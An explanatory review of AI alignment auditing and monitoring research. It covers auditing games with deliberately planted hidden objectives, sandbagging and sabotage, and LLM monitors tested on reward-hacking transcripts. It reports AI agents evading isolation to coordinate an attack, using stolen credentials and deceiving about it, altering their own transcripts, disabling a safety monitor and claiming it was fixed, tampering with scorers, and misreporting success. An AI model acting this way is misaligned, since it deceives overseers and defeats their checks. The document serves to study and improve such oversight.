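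However, many individual statements in the descriptions are false. The description of a text about Korean historical records, for instance, named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust general themes over details, and to give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring words. They could check these rules only for claims about the text, because nobody can look up whether a claim about the model's own reasoning is true.

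Training doesn't fully solve this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the reconstruction score compares activations without checking whether any claim is true, so a false statement can survive if it helps the reconstructor or makes no difference to it. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that longer training kept improving the reconstructions of Qwen3-8B's activations, but the descriptions' usefulness for identifying when a book was written or how the model had solved a maths problem peaked early and then declined. Rewarding true statements in a short final stage of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

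The same study gives good evidence that the descriptions can contain information the model will not report. Qwen3-8B usually guessed a book's period, an essay writer's native language or a blogger's age group more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

These tools are less useful for finding what caused a model's behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers had a model predict whether an edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. The predictor did no better with any of three tools that read activations than it did by reading the transcript alone, even after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night adjusting how it used them. When the edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly named the cause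 only 0.6% of the time. The same kinds of tools had clearly helped in auditing games, where researchers had deliberately trained a narrow fault into the model.

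## Can AI auditors find faults planted on purpose?

An alignment audit is a systematic search for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model. When a real audit finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the model is fine or the auditors missed something. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which they plant a fault in a model, give the model to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and see whether they find it. The altered model is called a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. The planted fault is a more reliable answer key than the published circuits that Haklay and colleagues had to use, because the researchers trained it into the model themselves.

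### The 2025 auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game with four teams of human auditors. The planted fault concerned reward models, which are AI models that score a chatbot's answers during training by imitating human judgement. A "red team" invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even one for an omelette.

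The red team first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on AI-written documents that described the 52 errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, as well as new ones that researchers introduced during testing. Nothing else connects these behaviours, so the red team concluded that the model had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models supposedly score highly. By default the model readily admitted this, so the red team also trained it never to give the real reason, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

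The four auditing teams had different levels of access to the model and its data, and three of them could study a representative sample of the training data. After exploring freely, each team learned one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the others. Only the three teams with training data succeeded.

The auditors started with simple methods. They chatted with the model and noted its quirks, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe. They asked it to rate its own character, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also tried prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue. When those words looked like a private note about what to leave out, the model sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models. But the breakthrough was finding the few training documents about reward-model errors. Once a team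 had those, it could read the list of errors or ask the model to recite it.

The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the sparse autoencoder features the sentence activated, and found one for reward-model errors. Anthropic at first thought this had extracted knowledge the model was concealing. A later check suggested a more mundane explanation, because an ordinary search of the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence found the relevant documents equally well.

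Unlike the search, the autoencoder could still help find causes inside the model. Searching the data for a chocolate omelette recipe returns more recipes, but features for reward-model errors were active while the model was writing one. Turning these features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

Some of the successful techniques depended on how the red team had trained the model. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B. In the original game, the model had revealed something about reward-model errors in 11.4% of samples when it continued a text about "the assistant" in the third person, and in 1.2% when it wrote the user's next message. Both rates were close to zero for the new model after it was trained not to confess. One autoencoder feature became active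 when the model exploited an error, but it also responded to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor might not have realised what it meant.

Auditors did worse in another game, described in *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026). A red team at the UK's AI Security Institute trained models to sandbag, which means to perform badly on purpose. The auditors tried ten detection methods, including some that used the models' internals, and none reliably identified the sandbagging models.

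### Replacing the human auditors

People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and few experts are available to recruit. An AI agent can replay a game as often as researchers like, with no memory of earlier attempts. In July 2025, Anthropic introduced three auditing agents and tested each on planted faults.

The investigator agent played the same game as the human teams, with chat, a search tool for the training data and interpretability tools. It succeeded in 13% of individual runs. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

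The pooled figure depends on both the number of attempts and whether someone can recognise the right report among the wrong ones without an answer key. If each run succeeds 13% of the time, ten independent runs include at least one success with probability $1 - 0.87^{10}$, or about 75%. Even the 13% may overstate the agent's ability, since Anthropic used this game to develop the agent as well as to test it.

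The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher describes. In 88% of runs, its test correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model to find anything worrying. It uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but only by producing many suspicious transcripts for a person to review.

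### How Petri builds a test

In October 2025, Anthropic released an open-source tool that works much like the third agent. It is called Petri, and it turns a short written instruction, known as a seed, into a full test:

1. A researcher writes the seed. It might ask whether a model will report wrongdoing that it discovers in a company's files.
2. An auditor model plans a scenario and sets it up for the target model, with a system prompt and tools. The tools don't exist, so the auditor makes up their results, including any emails or documents.
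3. The auditor talks to the target over many turns and adapts to its replies. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, or prefill the target's answer.
4. A judge model scores the transcript from 0 to 1 on qualities such as deception and sycophancy, so that researchers can read the worst cases first.

Petri can reveal behavior its users did not expect. In tests of whistleblowing, some models tried to report companies for harmless acts, such as dumping clean water in the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suspects that these models were following familiar story patterns more than trying to prevent harm.

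Capable models often detect that they are being tested, and may then behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two remedies. In one, a classifier checks each of the auditor's moves before the target sees it and sends back any that look implausible for rewriting. In the other, researchers rewrote the seeds with more realistic detail. On Claude models, the share of transcripts in which the target showed signs of detecting the test fell by a median of 47.3% with both remedies, 37.2% with the classifier alone and 21.7% with the new seeds alone.

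The extra realism buried some temptations in so much ordinary material that models missed them, and missing a chance to misbehave looks the same as declining it. The remedies also targeted cases in which a model writes that it is being tested, so it is unclear how much they help when a model notices the test but doesn't mention it.

Petri's third version has an add-on called Dish, which Anthropic designed to test the target with the system prompt and surrounding software it would have in real use. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, now develops Petri and offers more than 170 ready-made seeds in *Inspect Petri*.

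### AuditBench: 56 models with hidden behaviours

A single planted fault can't show which auditing tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user or self-promotion, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular settings, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests.

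The team planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, the model trained on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it trained on 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour.

On test prompts meant to draw out a confession, the transcript-trained models initially confessed about 9% of the time and the document-trained ones about 51%, according to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary of the work. The team then used two methods to train the models not to confess. One was supervised fine-tuning on rewritten answers that did not reveal the planted behaviour. The other, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. After KTO, the rates fell to about 1% and 2%. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of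 suppressing confessions gives the 56 models.

The investigator agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could write up to 25,000 tokens before making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if an AI judge decided that at least one guess was right. The team ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools, or 896 times per set.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
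|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text with no user or assistant turns. In user sampling, it writes the user's side of the conversation. In the scaffolded versions, a helper model writes varied prompts, runs them and gives the agent the results. Honesty steering uses a steering vector that the team calculated from the difference in activations between honest and dishonest answers.

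Petri scored low partly because most of its default seeds offer the target a chance to commit sabotage, which has little to do with these 14 behaviours. The scoring is also generous to every tool, because a tool can make nine wrong guesses out of ten without penalty. In a real audit, somebody would have to investigate all ten. Every model in the main comparison had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

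The agent's success rate varied widely between models. With scaffolded text completion, it found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models taught not to confess by supervised fine-tuning, and 82.6% on those taught with KTO. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on transcript-trained models. The gap makes sense, because a model trained on thousands of documents about its own fault will probably produce more of them when asked for raw text, so the tool may be detecting the training method as much as the behaviour.

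Transcript-trained models with KTO were the hardest to audit. The average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. White-box tools, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker training against confessions, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on models trained with KTO.

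### Why good evidence may not help an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator agent, by asking an AI judge whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but did not help the agent. The team calls this difference the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent often didn't make good use of its tools. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill the target's answers, it often supplied words the target would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding removes the need for the agent to think of good prompts, which explains much of the difference between the second and third rows of the table.

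A tool can also distract the agent from methods that were working. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with only chat, and in half of those runs they used the questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. They caught the models that defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but caught the models that protect animals in only 37, down from 60. Honesty steering instead made models confess to faults they did not have, and the agent investigated those faults.

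Even when the evidence was relevant, the agent sometimes failed to infer what it meant. On the model that hardcodes test answers, the autoencoder surfaced features for the format of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding but did not check for cheating. Petri's summaries of another model described its enthusiasm growing over a conversation. This was the planted behaviour, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

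In the successful cases, the evidence suggested a specific test. One of the document-trained models with the weaker training against confessions is sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed to features about AI governance, and 14 with activation oracles. User sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages, worked well on the model that praises Anthropic's researchers. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, so the agent tried claiming to work there too.

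These results come from using one small model as the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less scaffolding. A stronger agent would probably think of better prompts and tests, but it is less clear that it would overcome the resistance of the KTO-trained models, where almost nothing helped.

### Training a model to report its own faults

Shenoy and colleagues developed a tool whose output needs less interpretation. They trained hundreds of copies of one base model, giving each a different known behaviour. They then trained an introspection adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes any of these copies describe its behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach the adapter to another copy of the base model, one with a fault that was not included in the adapter's training, and ask it the same questions.

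With this tool, AuditBench's standard investigator succeeded 59% of the time, barely above the 58.0% for scaffolded text completion. The adapter helped more in the other games. The replica of the 2025 model reported 16 of its 52 behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. However, it never stated the objective behind them, which the human teams had to find.

The adapter reported some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers for the sandbagging models from the British game, compared with 15.8% for similar AuditBench models that did not sandbag. It therefore gave some signal where ten other methods had failed, but the 15.8% were false positives.

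### Three saboteurs and two harmless models

A company that uses AI to build its next AI needs to know whether its audits would catch a model working against the company. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. The saboteurs were overt, meaning the team had not trained them to hide from an audit. When an auditor asked one saboteur to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, it changed the monitor's detection functions to return nothing, then reported the problem as fixed.

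Anthropic's internal version of Petri tested all five models, using about 700 seeds to produce some 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who reviews such results in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He got all five right, putting the chance of sabotage at more than 97% for each saboteur and less than 50% for each harmless model. But one of the harmless models had written a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, which would have led to further checks in a real audit.

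The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, twenty transcripts showing sabotage among 2,000 can raise the average by at most 0.01. All five models also misbehaved more than the commercial Sonnet 4.5, erratically and in ways unrelated to sabotage, which obscured the effect of sabotage on the scores. Bowman found most of his evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself.

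The average scores would have identified all three saboteurs if there had been better-behaved models for comparison. The test was easy in other respects. A saboteur that made only small errors, of the kind an honest model might make, would leave no transcript that clearly showed sabotage. An auditor would have to notice that its work was slightly worse than it should be, and Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their agents do this effectively. A saboteur that recognised the audit might also behave well until it was over.

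### Looking for a behaviour by teaching it

The methods so far depend on what the model's answers or activations reveal. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, suggested instead measuring how easily a model learns the behaviour. A little training on examples of flattery should bring out a hidden tendency to flatter, while a model without that tendency should need more.

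The auditor trains the model on such examples but lets only a random fraction $p$ of the trainable weights change. A judge then scores how strongly the model shows the behaviour, and the auditor compares this score with the result of training all of them:

$$R(p) = \frac{\text{score after training a fraction } p}{\text{score after training all the trainable weights}}.$$

If $p$ is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour. When $p$ is between roughly 3% and 25%, a high value of $R$ suggests that the behaviour was already there.

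Kane and colleagues made five models that misbehaved only when their system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One left out warnings about obvious dangers. Ten standard attacks, using prefilling and changes of persona, failed to distinguish these models from harmless controls. Training 5% of the weights distinguished them for all five behaviours. The method also separated seven AuditBench models with 14 billion weights from the model they came from. The team had chosen these seven for how clearly they showed their stated behaviour before any further training.

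It also detected behaviours that nobody had planted. Earlier researchers had found that Gemma 3 27B, Google's open model, expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation. Gemma learned to do so openly when 15–25% of the trainable weights could change, while two models without this tendency could not reach the same share of their full score. An automated search had also found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model in which Tigges and colleagues studied neurons, sometimes falsely claims to have run code. With 5% of the trainable weights, $R$ was 0.64 for this behaviour, but zero for two behaviours the search had not found, recommending hard drugs and lashing out at the user.

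The main drawback is that the auditor has to suspect a behaviour and collect examples of it first. The method can therefore check a suspicion but, unlike the investigator in AuditBench, it can't find behaviours the auditor doesn't already suspect. It also doesn't reveal what triggers the behaviour. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm, or compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

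### Are planted faults like real ones?

All these scores could mislead if planted faults differ from those that arise in ordinary training. Most model organisms are made by briefly training a model on a single theme. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 of them and found that this training leaves a mark in the model's activations. A researcher can subtract the original model's activations from the new model's on the first few words of unrelated web pages, and the difference can show what the training was about. A fault that developed gradually, along with everything else the model learned, may leave no such mark.

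There is some evidence that faults are harder to find when they are not a recent addition. Shenoy and colleagues took two AuditBench behaviours and planted them either in the base model before the adapter was trained or after that training. Models with the adapter reported the behaviours 22% and 26% of the time when they were planted afterwards, but only 8% and 10% of the time when they were planted before. Both behaviours were artificial, but a fault from ordinary training would be more like one planted before the adapter was trained.

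Planting a fault can also make it harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a secret rule, such as when to buy a car. That training had reduced the models' chat quality to 85.7% of the original model's, and their written reasoning scored 46.7% of the original on a measure of how natural it looked. Wang and colleagues repaired much of this damage by planting the same rules again with a gentler method, training on pairs of better and worse answers.

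They then tried to recover the rules with several tools, including the logit lens, which shows a model's likely next words partway through its computation. The logit lens's results improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In another set of 19 models, its success correlated at 0.76 with the models' scores on a general knowledge test. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a tool can fail because the test model is broken. So a low score in an auditing game doesn't prove that a tool would do even worse on a real fault.

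One response is to make the test models more realistic. Wang and colleagues suggest mixing the weights of the altered model with those of the original:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{altered}}.$$

If $q$ is 1, the planted behaviour is at full strength, and if $q$ is 0, it is gone. At some value in between, the model may keep the behaviour but lose much of the damage. The researchers are more wary of a popular remedy, adding ordinary conversations to the training data to hide the traces. In some of the models they studied, this came with worse conversation and less natural reasoning. They also chose faults that a medical model might pick up by itself, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women.

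More realistic models would not settle how deeply a planted fault resembles a natural one. *Propensities Please* (2026) reports that a planted tendency to seek reward began to fade when researchers trained the model further for their experiment. They expect a natural tendency to last better, but they did not test one. AuditBench varies the training, on the grounds that nobody knows which version best matches future models. A tool that works on all four kinds of AuditBench model is more likely to work on future models than one that works only on the document-trained kind, but all four kinds were made by narrow training.

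The most direct answer is to test auditors on natural faults, and a few such tests exist. In addition to the results on Gemma and Qwen, Anthropic reports that its red-teaming agent found behaviours in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, including a "spiritual bliss" state that its conversations could settle into. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), AI auditors from three model families read agents' transcripts and flagged all five known cases in which the agents had gamed an evaluation. But researchers can score an auditor only on natural faults that someone has already found, and those are likely to be the easier ones. Planted faults can be as subtle as the red team can make them.

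## Can AI be relied on to read the records other AI leaves?

Researchers who plant a fault in a model can tell whether an auditor has found it. After a real failure, investigators have only the records that the agents left, which may be too long for anyone to read. Three researchers faced this problem in August 2026 when they investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gave most of the reading to AI and published a frank account of what went wrong.

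### The Hugging Face investigation

Two of the investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the attack to a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to break into test programs, but an estimated 30–40% of the targets were impossible to break into in the required way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and began looking for ways to cheat the benchmark's automated scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

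The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. In *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) compares the transcripts alone to 10,000 typical novels. One person reading a novel a day would take 27 years to finish them.

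The messages were also hard to understand. The first one on the main board read "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", one agent's request for help with an impossible task. The investigators at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. They learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name.

Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, often by managing large groups of other agents. OpenAI provided the computing for free. The investigators estimate that it would have cost about $400,000 at normal prices, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI also raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

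Much of the work consisted of twelve "sweeps", each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in sections, listed the entries that showed the behaviour, and rated each from 1 to 5 for importance. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, searched the transcripts for context, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read the write-ups and checked what they could against the original records.

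The records were too long for the investigators to read, and the AI analysts that read them instead wrote well over a thousand pages of reports. These were often hard to follow and failed to highlight the most important findings. For three of the twelve sweeps, the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the analysis.

### What the AI analysts got wrong

Some of the mistakes were factual. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An agent that searched all the transcripts for anything interesting found some real conflicts between agents, but many of its other claims were wrong. Some agents had altered parts of their own transcripts, and a search for these cases found 96 but missed several others.

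Other mistakes were errors of judgement, which are harder to catch because every fact in a misleading account may be correct. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to open a pull request (a proposed code change) in a private Hugging Face repository. The change was malicious, but the agent described it as temporary network diagnostics. The AI analyst's write-up did not make clear that the agent had been malicious and deceptive.

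The investigators had a second AI analyst, using the same model as the first, review the episode. Its opinion was worse than the first analyst's. It suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, and one reason it gave was that the agent had approval from "the board", meaning the message board where the agents were planning the attack. Albergotti compares this to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers had approved the job.

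The investigators often could not read enough of a transcript to check the stories their analysts had selected. They worry that their report may make the agents look less deceptive than they were, or more impressive and better coordinated.

The investigators also could not rule out that the analysts were lying. The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, as were about 5% of the agents in the attack, and those agents had knowingly taken part in activity outside their task. (The other agents were copies of an OpenAI research model that the investigators could not use.) Reading about agents that worked together against their instructions might have made the analysts more likely to do the same. The investigators noticed no specific lie but were not confident they would have detected one.

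According to Wijk and colleagues, METR had already found in its frontier risk report of May 2026 that agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts, and that they often broke rules and acted deceptively on hard tasks. Better prompts helped somewhat in the Hugging Face investigation, but the investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

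However, the investigators say that a similar investigation in six days would have been "completely infeasible" without AI. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation" because it depended so heavily on AI analysis. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a paradox in which people may need AI to investigate AI as it becomes more powerful.

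### Work the investigators could check

The AI analysts were more useful on questions whose answers the investigators could test, such as when each event had happened. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. An analyst found moments when an agent had seen the current time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the times of the actions in between. The investigators tested this method by removing known times one by one and checking how well it reproduced them.

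In about 139,000 such tests, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the real time, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. These tests were easier than the real task because they mostly covered stretches of transcript with many known times. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were within a few minutes.

The investigators also had to find out how much of the agents' activity was missing from their records. On the second visit, when they had only about 285 transcripts, they chose 100 messages at random and had an AI analyst look for the agent that wrote each one. Of the 15 messages related to the attack, the analyst matched only three to a transcript. A more detailed search by OpenAI matched six. The analyst therefore missed half of these matches, but it correctly showed that most of the activity was missing.

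OpenAI then supplied a much larger set of transcripts. This time the analyst found the exact action that produced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages and identified a likely author for six of the other seven. The investigators concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the message board.

In both cases the AI could make many small errors without changing the conclusion, and the investigators could estimate how large those errors were. They had no comparable way to measure how often the analysts misread an agent's motives.

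### Testing AI readers on labelled transcripts

To measure how often an AI reader misses misbehaviour, researchers need transcripts that people have already checked. METR's *MALT* (2025) contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on software and research tasks. People checked 2,690 of them and found that 1,014 were harmless and 1,676 contained some behaviour of interest.

METR concentrated on two kinds of behaviour, reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a task in a way its designers did not intend. For example, when METR asked one agent to make a training script run faster, the agent skipped the training and submitted the original model as the result. Sandbagging means performing badly on purpose, which could let a model hide a dangerous ability.

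METR found 103 transcripts in which models reward hacked without being prompted to. It found no severe cases of natural sandbagging, so it created some by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform without getting caught. The model's reasoning often mentioned those instructions, and METR had another model edit the mentions out.

METR then used language models as monitors. A monitor read each transcript in chunks, with the opening messages repeated each time for context, and scored it from 0 to 10. The best monitors scored a randomly chosen case of reward hacking higher than a randomly chosen harmless transcript 96% of the time. For sandbagging, the figure was 91%.

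Using such scores requires a threshold above which the monitor flags a transcript. A lower threshold catches more misbehaviour but also flags more harmless transcripts. METR chose thresholds with a false-positive rate of 5%, because its staff could review about that many false alarms during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging.

Some of the misses were surprising. In one task, an agent was supposed to make a program run faster, but it changed the clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time, and explained this in a code comment. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the transcript a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. METR had put little effort into improving its prompts and expected better prompts and models to prevent many such failures.

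The sandbagging result may be too optimistic, because many of the staged examples are obvious: the model wrote out its plan to underperform. Monitors did worse at detecting sandbagging when METR hid this written reasoning from them. Hiding it made little difference for reward hacking, which usually leaves evidence in the code. A model that sandbagged skilfully might produce a transcript that looked just like a weaker model's honest attempt. METR suggests comparing a model's results across many tasks, because a single transcript may contain no evidence of sandbagging.

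### What newer models changed

Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated METR's test a year later in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*. They used two of the original monitors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best monitors this time caught nearly all the reward hacking but only around 80% of the sandbagging.

So a year of progress almost solved the first problem on this dataset and did little for the second. A likely reason is that a better reader can spot more of the evidence in a transcript, but only if the transcript contains it. In one case, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 edited the function that scored its work so that every answer would pass. It also wrote in its reasoning that the official scorer would believe every submission was correct. Every monitor caught it.

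Hall and Thompson also tried two other Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to classify the transcripts. A different prompt might have worked, but Hall and Thompson stayed close to METR's original wording to keep the results comparable. The Hugging Face investigators had a similar problem at first, because safety filters meant to stop people from using GPT-5.6 Sol for hacking also interfered with its analysis of the attack. OpenAI then gave the investigators access without those filters, and they describe this access as crucial. An auditor without such help from the developer might find that the most capable models refuse to read the most important records.

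### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that catches 80% of cases with 5% false alarms is less useful when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a company uses it to check one million transcripts, and 1,000 of them contain serious misbehaviour. The detector flags 800 of those. It also flags 5% of the 999,000 harmless transcripts, which is another 49,950. Fewer than 2% of the 50,750 flagged transcripts contain serious misbehaviour.

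In general, suppose a share $\pi$ of transcripts is bad, and the detector catches a share $t$ of the bad ones and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones. Then

$$\text{share of flags that are real} = \frac{t\pi}{t\pi + f(1-\pi)} .$$

The table gives the results for one million transcripts when $t$ is 80% and $f$ is 5%.

| Share of transcripts that are bad | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
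|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160,000 | 40,000 | 80% |
| 2% | 16,000 | 49,000 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 80 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

This is easy to overlook when testing a detector, because misbehaviour is far more common in test sets than in ordinary use. MALT has 1,505 transcripts of staged sandbagging-like behaviour and 1,014 checked harmless ones. With the same detection rates, about 96% of the flags on these transcripts would be correct. METR warns that the proportions in MALT don't show how common these behaviours are, because of how it selected the transcripts.

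Reviewing the 50,750 flags in the example at ten minutes each would take a person more than four working years. For half the flags to be real, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.08%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag only about one of MALT's checked harmless transcripts, so a dataset of that size is too small to show whether a detector meets that standard.

The company could have a second detector check everything the first one flagged. If the second had the same detection rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, 640 real flags and about 2,500 false ones would remain. About a fifth of the flags would be real, but missed cases would rise from 200 to 360. If both detectors tended to make the same mistakes, as the two analysts did with the pull request, many more false flags would remain.

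A higher threshold would also reduce the false alarms, but it would miss more cases. METR found it hard to adjust the threshold precisely, because its monitors rarely gave scores between 0 and 10. GPT-5's scores were more spread out than those of the other monitors.

### Estimating how common misbehaviour is

Hall and Thompson conclude that the monitors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but that they are extremely useful for estimating how often misbehaviour happens. An estimate can allow for a detector's mistakes without anyone knowing which transcripts they affect. If the detector flags a share $q$ of all transcripts, then

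$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{t-f} .$$

If 2% of transcripts are bad, for example, the detector will flag 6.5% of all transcripts. Treating every flag as real would give an estimate more than three times the true rate, but the formula gives $(6.5-5)/(80-5)$, which is 2%.

This works only if the detection rates are accurate. Suppose researchers measure a false-positive rate of 5% on about 1,000 harmless transcripts, but the true rate is 6%. An error of that size is quite possible with that many transcripts. If 20% of transcripts are bad, the formula gives 21%, which is close enough for most purposes. If 2% are bad, it gives 3.3%. If 0.1% are bad, it gives 1.4%, which is fourteen times the true figure.

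For rare behaviour, it is safer to have people check a random sample of the flags. In the example with one million transcripts, they could review 2,000 of the 50,750 flags and would expect to find about 32 real cases. That many would imply about 800 real cases among all the flags and, if the detector catches 80%, about 1,000 in total. Chance alone could make the estimate wrong by about a third, but the review would take one person about two months, whereas checking every flag would take more than four years. A random sample of 2,000 from all the transcripts would contain only about two real cases.

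The weak point of the estimate is the 80%, which comes from examples that are probably easier to detect than real misbehaviour. If the detector catches only 40% of the real cases, the true total is twice the estimate, and reviewing more flags won't uncover the error. Comparisons over time are safer. If the detector stays the same and the misbehaviour doesn't become harder to spot, a rise in the number of real cases among the flags probably means that misbehaviour has increased.

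*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research group Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained severe cases of agents evading monitoring, and about 2% contained severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the set. A company could use figures like these to decide whether a new model was safer than the last one, even if it missed some bad sessions.

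An estimate is not enough when a single missed case, such as an agent sabotaging a safety system, could do great harm. In the example, the 200 cases the detector misses are scattered among the 949,250 transcripts it did not flag. A person choosing from these at random would have to read about 4,700 to find one. The missed cases may also include the most serious ones, since an agent that misbehaves skilfully is harder to detect.

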